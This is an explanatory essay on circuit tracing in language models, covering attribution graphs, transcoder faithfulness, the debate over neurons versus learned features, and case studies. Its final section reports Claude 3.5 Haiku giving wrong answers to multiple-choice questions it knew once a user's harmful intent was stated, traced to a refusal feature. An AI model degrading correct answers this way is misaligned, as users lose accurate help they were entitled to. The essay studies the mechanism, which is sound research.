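Researchers then group features by hand into supernodes. In a prompt about a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym. Grouping is also necessary because features are often narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for all twelve.

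Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic methods, but none could produce all the groups of features they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Grouping by hand leaves room for judgement, and the simplified diagrams in the case studies are even more selective. They leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, so Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the output the diagrams explain.

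### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers test its predictions in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, fix those layers' outputs at the calculated values, and let later MLP layers respond normally. They keep the attention patterns frozen. Adding a feature's decoder vectors at every layer during the run could count the effect twice, because a later layer may already respond to the change in an earlier one.

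This procedure, constrained patching, nearly guarantees some of the agreement. If we suppress the Jordan feature in the example, the input to the basketball feature has to fall, because the change passes through the same frozen linear path that defines the edge. We learn more from checking whether the fall in the basketball feature then affects later features and the answer as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects.

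Setting features to zero may change the answer too little, so researchers commonly set them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Such tests can confirm the direction of an effect, but not the exact weight of an edge.

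### Michael Jordan in the 18-layer model

The 18-layer model continues "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths in the graph. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" through features that promote naming a sport, and it raises "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other runs from a group of features labelled "Michael Jordan and other celebrities" through basketball features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". Some groups also connect directly to the answer through attention heads alone.

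Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features in between also had a large effect. These results are evidence for two parallel paths, which closely resemble the subject heads and relation heads in Chughtai and colleagues' additive account.

They are weaker evidence against the view that the relation selects what heads read from the subject. Suppose that suppressing the "sport" features would normally reduce a head's attention to "Jordan" from 0.75 to 0.25. The edge from the Jordan feature to the basketball feature in the example would then shrink from 3 to 1. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both the graph and the experiment, so neither could have revealed this change.

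The graph also does not solve the lookup problem that the Google DeepMind team could not solve. The "Michael Jordan" group contains a layer 1 feature that already recognises the full name, features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues call the mechanisms at the name complex and combine them into one box.

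### From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which seems to require two facts. The model answers "Austin". It could first identify Texas and then find its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The "Texas" features and this group both lead to features that promote "Austin". A shortcut also leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

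When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the "Texas" features mostly unchanged. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

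In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They identified the features for California by running the same question with Oakland instead of Dallas. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the "Texas" features and activating the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, since Dallas was still in the prompt. Some replacements that were not US states also worked but needed stronger activation, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the mechanism.

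The swap shows that the model can use a representation of the state to choose a capital, but not how much of the original answer came through the Texas representation and how much through the shortcut. The Dallas example is also a selected success, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What the graph leaves out

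Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention, so they can trace what a head moves between positions but not why it attended there. In the acronym example, "National" had little influence on the answer, and they suspect it mainly affected attention patterns. They found the graphs essentially useless when the answer depends crucially on where heads attend, as in the Aunt Sally and World War II prompts. QK attribution later addressed part of this problem.

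The graph also shows only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature staying inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the names of well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore omits both these features and the suppression that lets the model answer. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". This works when researchers know what to compare, but searching through tens of millions of inactive features is much harder.

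Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the weights between features belong to the transcoder and describe the model only as far as the transcoder's approximation is accurate. The attributions come with no bound on the error this approximation introduces.

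Finally, each graph covers one prompt. In a joint review, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations compare graphs to "execution traces" of a program. A graph can show how a model reached Austin from Dallas, but not directly how it stores facts in general. In principle, a CLT's weights could provide a more general picture, because the direct connection between two features is the same for every prompt. But many large weights connect features that are never active together, so Ameisen and colleagues had to use data on which features occur together to restrict or reweight the connections before most of them made sense.

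### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so replications on open models are an important check. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds the graphs and runs interventions, and repeated the Dallas experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They also found "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to 10 times their original values, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely output at 30.3%. The same intermediate step therefore exists in a much smaller model from another company, although the intervention was far stronger than any normal variation in these features.

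In the same study, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", the Spanish version of the basketball prompt. The graph separated features for basketball from features for Spanish. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their values, the model continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The intervention changed the language and preserved the sport, but the new text put Jordan on the wrong team.

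*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on a task that had already been studied. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a later year. An earlier study had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the starting year. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 590,000 features, and the resulting replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 small 59% of the time.

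Many of the features it found were relevant, but the results were less clear than in the neuron study. The highest-ranked feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, and one promoted numbers that were too small. A more surprising feature promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active at "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire selected all the features using a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might remove some of the distracting ones.

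Later tools extended the method to more models. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists transcoders for open models of up to 27 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training CLTs and building graphs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies per-layer transcoders to a version of Gemma 3 that also processes images.

These experiments also tested whether CLTs are worth the extra resources they require. In the joint review, CLTs generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. The researchers also trained a variant of per-layer transcoders further to match GPT-2's output. Its KL divergence from the original model fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but its replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore match the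 output better while its graph becomes slightly harder to trace back to the prompt.

Training a new dictionary may not be necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons when they set weakly active neurons to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built graphs from neurons with a newer attribution method and compared them with per-layer transcoders at the same number of active units. In the practical range of 10 to 100 units, one family of transcoders for Gemma had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but another type did not. The advantage of learned features depends on how researchers train them and how they calculate the graph's edges.

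### Replacing attention as well

The original method replaces only the MLP layers, but attention can be replaced with sparse units too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which imitates an attention layer with many more, smaller heads, only a few of which are active at each token. Each head's OV circuit reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so the head can move only one number between positions, whereas an ordinary head in GPT-2 XL can move 64.

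The Lorsa researchers combined these units with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered an induction circuit. They found no behaviour more interesting than that, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University then applied the combination to Qwen3-1.7B and called the result a complete replacement model. The graphs with learned attention units on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* page are based on this replacement model.

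Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, presented a new version of the Dallas graph with these attention nodes. Such a graph can include the step missing from the original, in which something in the prompt directs a unit towards "Dallas". But Lorsa units are also trained approximations, so they add a second source of reconstruction error. A unit that moves only one number may also split up a job that the original head does as a whole.

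Another option is to simplify the model's attention before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections had no effect, then compared ten attribution graphs with those of the original model. On average, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the attention's contribution to an edge. The resulting graphs are much easier to read, but they explain the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

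## Whether a replacement model works the way the original does

An attribution graph explains the original model only if the replacement model reaches its answers the same way the original does. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness and test it by making the same change inside both models and comparing the effects. The replacement is more faithful when the effects are more similar.

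Matching the original model's output is much easier than matching how it computes that output. Suppose one part of the original computes x² and the replacement computes 2x. On a prompt where x is 3, the original gives 9 and the replacement gives 6, so the local replacement model adds an error term of 3 to match the original exactly. If we then raise x to 4, the original gives 16 but the local replacement model gives 11, because the error term is fixed at 3 and doesn't correct how the output depends on x.

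Circuit faithfulness doesn't cover this problem either, because it concerns the model's own heads and layers, whereas transcoder features are new parts trained to match the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original's, and so make errors on unusual inputs.

### How the two models react to interventions

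Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much each later feature changed in the original model. They compared these effects with the influence the graphs predicted. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation), averaged 0.72. Influence through the graph also predicted changes in the model's output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

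This is good evidence that the graphs identify features worth examining, but it doesn't show whether they predict the size of an effect. If a graph predicts effects of 1, 2 and 3 and the real ones are 1, 10 and 100, the rank correlation is still perfect. The comparison also ignored signs, so a prediction could count as a success even if the graph shows one feature promoting another that it actually suppresses. Effects along direct edges were nearly guaranteed, which probably raised the measured correlation too.

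A second experiment tested the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers disturbed the residual stream at one token in both this model and the original, for example by changing an earlier feature. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed state from the disturbed one and compared the two models' changes. One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For example, a real change of (1, 0) and a predicted change of (0.8, 0.6) would give both numbers.

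The errors compounded over further layers. The predicted direction became gradually less accurate, while the predicted size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation divisors are responsible. In the original model, a disturbance that lengthens the state also raises the divisor, which limits the disturbance's later effect. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction. Their error was smaller after one layer, but with the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster.

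The researchers froze attention in the original model too, so these figures exclude any difference between the two models in where heads would have attended after the change.

### A shorter path can hide a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can merge a chain of features into one layer, as they did with the Copenhagen features in the Zagreb prompt. If later layers merely amplify "Copenhagen", merging loses little information and makes it less likely that one missing feature breaks the chain. But the CLT graph left out an interaction that appeared in the graph from per-layer transcoders, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two concepts then reinforced each other.

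The table gives an invented version of such a chain. In the CLT's version, a single layer 1 feature makes all four additions.

| Layer | Original model | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 1 to Copenhagen | Adds 1 to Copenhagen |
| 2 | Reads Copenhagen (1), adds 1 to Denmark | Adds 1 to Denmark |
| 3 | Reads Denmark (1), adds 1 to Copenhagen | Adds 1 to Copenhagen |
| 4 | Reads Copenhagen (2), adds 2 to Denmark | Adds 2 to Denmark |

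Both models end with 2 for Copenhagen and 3 for Denmark. Suppose we erase Denmark after layer 2. In the original, layer 3 then adds nothing and layer 4 adds only 1, so Denmark ends at 1. The CLT's feature has already read its input, so it still adds 2 in layer 4, and the replacement model predicts that Denmark ends at 2. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful to the extent that the original contains such a chain. The per-layer graph can't settle whether it does, because its features are approximations too.

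### Why training can reward the shortcut

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, avoids this uncertainty with a model whose mechanism the researchers built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The output should be positive only if a differs from b and c differs from d. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the first MLP layer computes

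e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If we change d to 1, g and i fall to 0. The second layer depends on the first layer's results, and erasing e to h between the layers always gives i = 0.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. A graph of this CLT would show the inputs causing i directly and would wrongly predict that erasing e to h leaves i unchanged. Per-layer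 transcoders trained on the same model kept the two steps, since a first-layer feature could not write the second layer's output.

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one vector, d. The penalty for a feature with activation a is tanh(c·|d|·a). Suppose c and a are 1 and each decoder vector has length 1. Two features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. One feature that writes to both layers has a joined length of √2, so its penalty is tanh(√2) = 0.89. Inactive features add nothing to the penalty, so a large lookup table has a small penalty if few of its entries are active at once.

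One proposed remedy is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors. In this example, if the sum stays inside the tanh, the shortcut's penalty rises only to tanh(2) = 0.96, still less than 1.52. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. Training would then take less compute, but a long computation could still collapse within each window of layers.

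Lookup tables grow quickly with the number of inputs, which limits how far the toy result extends. With 20 pairs of inputs instead of two, about a million combinations would make the expression true. A CLT for a language model can't store every combination, so it may have to learn intermediate steps for computations that combine many inputs. It seems more likely to use a lookup table for recall of common facts and phrases, because that recall can depend on a few tokens that often occur together.

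### Signs of collapse in language models

The same researchers looked for the effect in GPT-2 small. Their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders with a similar set-up had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, nearly all the direct contributions to the answer in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contributions built up steadily through the model.

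We would expect both results if CLTs skip steps. But a CLT that correctly merged repeated amplification would also favour early layers, because it would represent each concept where it first appears. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the layers independently write the same concept, but fail if a later layer transforms an intermediate result.

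The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", a passage Gemma 2 has memorised, and the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, some late features promoted any form of "sell", and others promoted present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb features and resembled a lookup from the licence's wording to the answer.

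The verb features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. So they correspond to something the model can use outside this text, which the CLT graph omits. The CLT's architecture may not have caused the omission, because the two dictionaries came from different developers and differed in more than whether features could write across layers. The researchers also acknowledge that the model might rely on a shallow lookup here, in which case the CLT would be right.

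### Large weights with no useful role

Features in superposition overlap, so reading the weights between them directly, instead of one prompt's graph, can mislead even if the features are right. If one feature writes along (1, 0) and another reads along (−0.5, 0.87), the weight between them is −0.5, whether or not that connection helps the model's performance. Interference weights are connections of this kind that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

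In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They described its MLP layer with a transcoder and multiplied out the matrices, which gave about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

For example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The contributions through attention and the MLP layer also favour wrong tokens, but all three routes give "E" a fairly high score, and their sum is highest for "E". Someone who read only the largest weight would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN".

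Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's prediction error when they remove the weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the removal changes the predicted probabilities, in either direction:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of the variance of a,

where a lists what the weight adds to each token's logit, and the variance weights each token by its probability. If a weight adds 2 to a token with a probability of 50%, its effectiveness in that context is 0.5. If the token has a probability of 0.1%, it is only 0.002. A large weight therefore has little effect if the rest of the model has already ruled out the token it favours.

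Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size alone is a poor guide to whether a weight helps. Effectiveness was a better guide, since the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of −ln p), and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07.

Even so, far too many weights remained to read. In a random sample, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Many of those may be noise around zero, but tens of percent of the sample were still positive by a statistically clear margin. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 45 million. Both counts exceed the original model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference isn't enough and that a better set of units might make the weights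 much sparser.

### The case for the model's own neurons

Another response is to drop the learned features. A graph of a model's own neurons has no reconstruction error and involves no second network that could skip one of the model's steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Some used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as the units, although each entry mixes many neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the neurons' activations instead were about 100 times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues used activations, but set the weak ones to zero rather than tracing all neurons as they had traced features.

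Arora and colleagues also changed the attribution method. Their method, RelP, freezes attention, normalisation and part of each neuron's activation function, then calculates slopes in the simplified model. Where the model multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the slopes so that the contributions add up correctly. For 3 × 4 = 12, the ordinary slopes would give each number a contribution of 12, for a total of 24, while RelP gives each a contribution of 6.

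The method was tested on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to prefer "have" to "has". About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. With RelP, neurons did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders at the same circuit size. The connections were less sparse, and keeping more than 80% of the preference took about 100,000 edges, too many to inspect one by one.

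Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a CLT. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other state capitals. On most of 50 similar questions, steering one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state. The agreement between two models and two kinds of unit is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons knowing which groups to expect.

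*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that groups and labels neurons automatically. It records which input tokens drive each neuron and which outputs the neuron affects. On the same task, its labels predicted the neurons' effects on the output better than human labels did (an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.65) and predicted their inputs about as well. The eight preceding tokens largely explained a neuron's activation only in the first three layers, so a label based on the words just before a neuron activates can be misleading.

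### Goodfire's argument that neurons are clean

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) makes a broader claim. It estimates from preliminary audits of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be strongly positive or strongly negative has two.

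Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, which came from an image network called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as neurons that extend what they already detect during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

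Whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job depends partly on how one defines a job. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks (experts) and a router selects a few for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all their causal effect.

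Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they evaluated. From the description alone, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. The second result is more impressive because the first test used random text for its comparison passages. For a neuron that responds only to Colorado, the description "US states" would be too broad, but it would still separate Colorado passages from most random ones.

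Anthropic fellows Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view by studying factual recall. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. This makes the lookup that the Google DeepMind team couldn't explain seem more tractable, although a list of related neurons doesn't explain how they combine to select one athlete's sport.

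### The sceptics' replies

The 92.2% figure excludes the shared expert that processes every token in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. As inneratom-ai (2026) notes in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when we count the shared expert, compared with 7.8% when we don't.

inneratom-ai also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons also looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons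 look almost as selective. This check did not cover the model Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found. A circuit for choosing between "have" and "has" must preserve one preference, whereas the 286,000 neurons must preserve the probabilities of all tokens on ordinary text. A model could have a small, readable circuit for each question and still use an unmanageable number of neurons overall.

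What a neuron appears to do also depends on the texts researchers examine, as testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A description that works on a large sample of ordinary text may miss a role the neuron plays only in unusual situations, which are often the ones interpretability researchers most want to anticipate.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the activations, explained the early image network AlexNet more completely and more clearly than neurons did. If Cammarata is right about architecture, this result wouldn't extend to newer networks.

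### What would decide between features and neurons

A fair comparison would hold the loss in accuracy equal across methods and count the units and edges each one needs. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had far fewer active features per token than the largest Gemma 3 model has neurons (286,000), but a small count is less useful if the error terms contain the part of the computation we want to explain.

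Both methods also need a control, such as an untrained network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If neurons or features from an untrained network received similar scores for clear descriptions, those scores would be weak evidence of what the original network learned in training.

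The most direct test is to choose a unit, use the graph to predict how changing it will affect later units and the answer, and then make that change in the original model without freezing attention. Using neurons as units doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because RelP graphs also treat a nonlinear model as linear around one prompt. The predictions should include the size and direction of each effect, and they should cover prompts that were not used to build the graph or label its units.

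The better unit may also depend on the purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons in open models steered behaviour about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron can be good enough for steering even if researchers don't fully know when it becomes active, but explaining how a model recalled a fact requires knowing both what activates a unit and what the unit affects.

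## From a traced mechanism to an explanation of behaviour

Even a perfectly accurate attribution graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" would explain only why the model wrote "basketball" on that prompt. Questions about behaviour are broader. We may want to know why a model invents facts about some people but declines to answer about others. For a traced mechanism to answer such a question, it has to meet four conditions:

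- Coverage: it accounts for most of the computation behind the behaviour.
- Recurrence: it operates on most of the prompts where the behaviour occurs.
- Simplification: predictions made from the analyst's simplified diagram, and not just from the full graph, turn out to be right.
- Length: it accounts for a whole answer and not only for one token.

A mechanism can meet one condition and fail another. Suppose it supplies 90% of the push towards an invented answer on the prompt where researchers found it, but operates on only 30% of the prompts that produce invented answers. If its share is 90% wherever it operates, and the total push is equally strong on every prompt, it supplies only 27% of the push overall.

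### Why a model invents a fact

When used as a plain text predictor, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same model, acting as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that learning to predict text encourages plausible guesses, and later training teaches the assistant not to make them.

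They traced the first token of the apology. Features for sport promoted naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that are active across assistant conversations activate the "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this effect and seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. On the question about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball".

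This arrangement can produce a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

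In an invented version of the mechanism, k is the strength of the known-entity features, u is any extra push from the unfamiliar-name features, and

"can't answer" = max(0, 4 + u − 2k).

The model declines if the result exceeds 2. When u = 0, Batkin (k = 0) gives 4 and Jordan (k = 3) gives 0. A familiar researcher with k = 1.5 gives 1, so the model answers whether or not it can recall a paper. The check depends on how familiar the name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can recall the requested fact.

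Interventions support the main idea. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, and once chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". Lindsey and colleagues also cite Ferrando and colleagues (2024), who used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities. Those features causally affected whether a model judged it could answer.

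Coverage is weaker. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests the traced features are only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question also failed to make the model decline, although a diagram with an arrow from "unfamiliar name" to "can't answer" suggests it should. This failure is consistent with the account, since raising u from 0 to 1 for Jordan in the formula changes the sum from −2 to −1, which still gives 0. But predicting the result requires knowing the sizes of the effects, and the diagram shows only arrows.

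The Karpathy example also doesn't establish how often this mechanism produces invented facts. Researchers could test that by comparing the features' activity over hundreds of names for which the model answers correctly, invents an answer or declines. The features should be active for both correct and invented answers, so they can explain why the model answered but not why the answer was false. Explaining the false answer would also require knowing why recall failed to produce a real paper. Lindsey and colleagues regard the model's choice as a reasonable guess, given Karpathy's field.

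### Why a model chooses the wrong option

In a later study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a mechanism on a set of prompts. They collected 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

Guessing would give about 50%, and a model that reliably avoided the right answer would score far lower. We can't tell from the average whether the model was close to guessing on every question or consistently wrong on about half of them.

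A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which suggests that the harmful statement didn't usually change which answer the model represented as true. The attention heads often attended more to the wrong option. If they had selected the right option and a late layer had then reversed the choice, they should have attended more to the right one.

The researchers therefore examined the attention scores with QK attribution. Normally, a query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer matches the "correct answer" feature in the keys. After a harmful statement, features for harmful content in the keys also interacted with a refusal feature in the queries, which lowered the scores. On other texts, the refusal feature is active when the assistant detects harm and offers an alternative, so the researchers call it "refuse and redirect". Its interaction with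 the harm features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature.

Suppressing this one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, a net recovery of about 58 of the 67 lost answers. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, which is strong evidence that the feature affects accuracy through attention.

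An invented example shows what the account predicts. Suppose an option's attention score starts at 3 if the option is correct and 0 if it is not. While the refusal feature is active, the score drops by 2 for each unit of the harm feature at that option. The harm feature has a strength of 2 at the correct option and 0.5 at the wrong one. The last column gives the accuracy that Goel and colleagues measured.

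| Condition | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Attention to right option | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 3 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Harmful statement | −1 | −1 | 50% | 48.1% |
| Refusal feature suppressed | 3 | 0 | 95% | 93% |
| Harm feature raised to 2 at wrong option | −1 | −4 | 95% | 81% |
| Harm feature suppressed at right option | 3 | −1 | 98% | No consistent recovery |

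The last row doesn't fit the simple account. If harm features at the right option drive attention away from it, suppressing them there should restore that attention. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm through several features spread over many layers, so that suppressing one isn't enough. They also found that the dictionary's reconstruction error interacts with the refusal feature in ways they could not fully describe. Their account therefore explains how attention is disrupted much better than how the model decides that an option is harmful.

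The mechanism recurs across the 129 questions, but these all share one format. The researchers found similar interactions when a user listed medical symptoms and the model recommended a doctor, and when a user wanted a fake invoice and the model offered a legitimate template. They have not yet shown that the same feature causes those responses. The base model, before its training as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements, so that training must have produced the behaviour. It may have created the mechanism or extended one that already existed.

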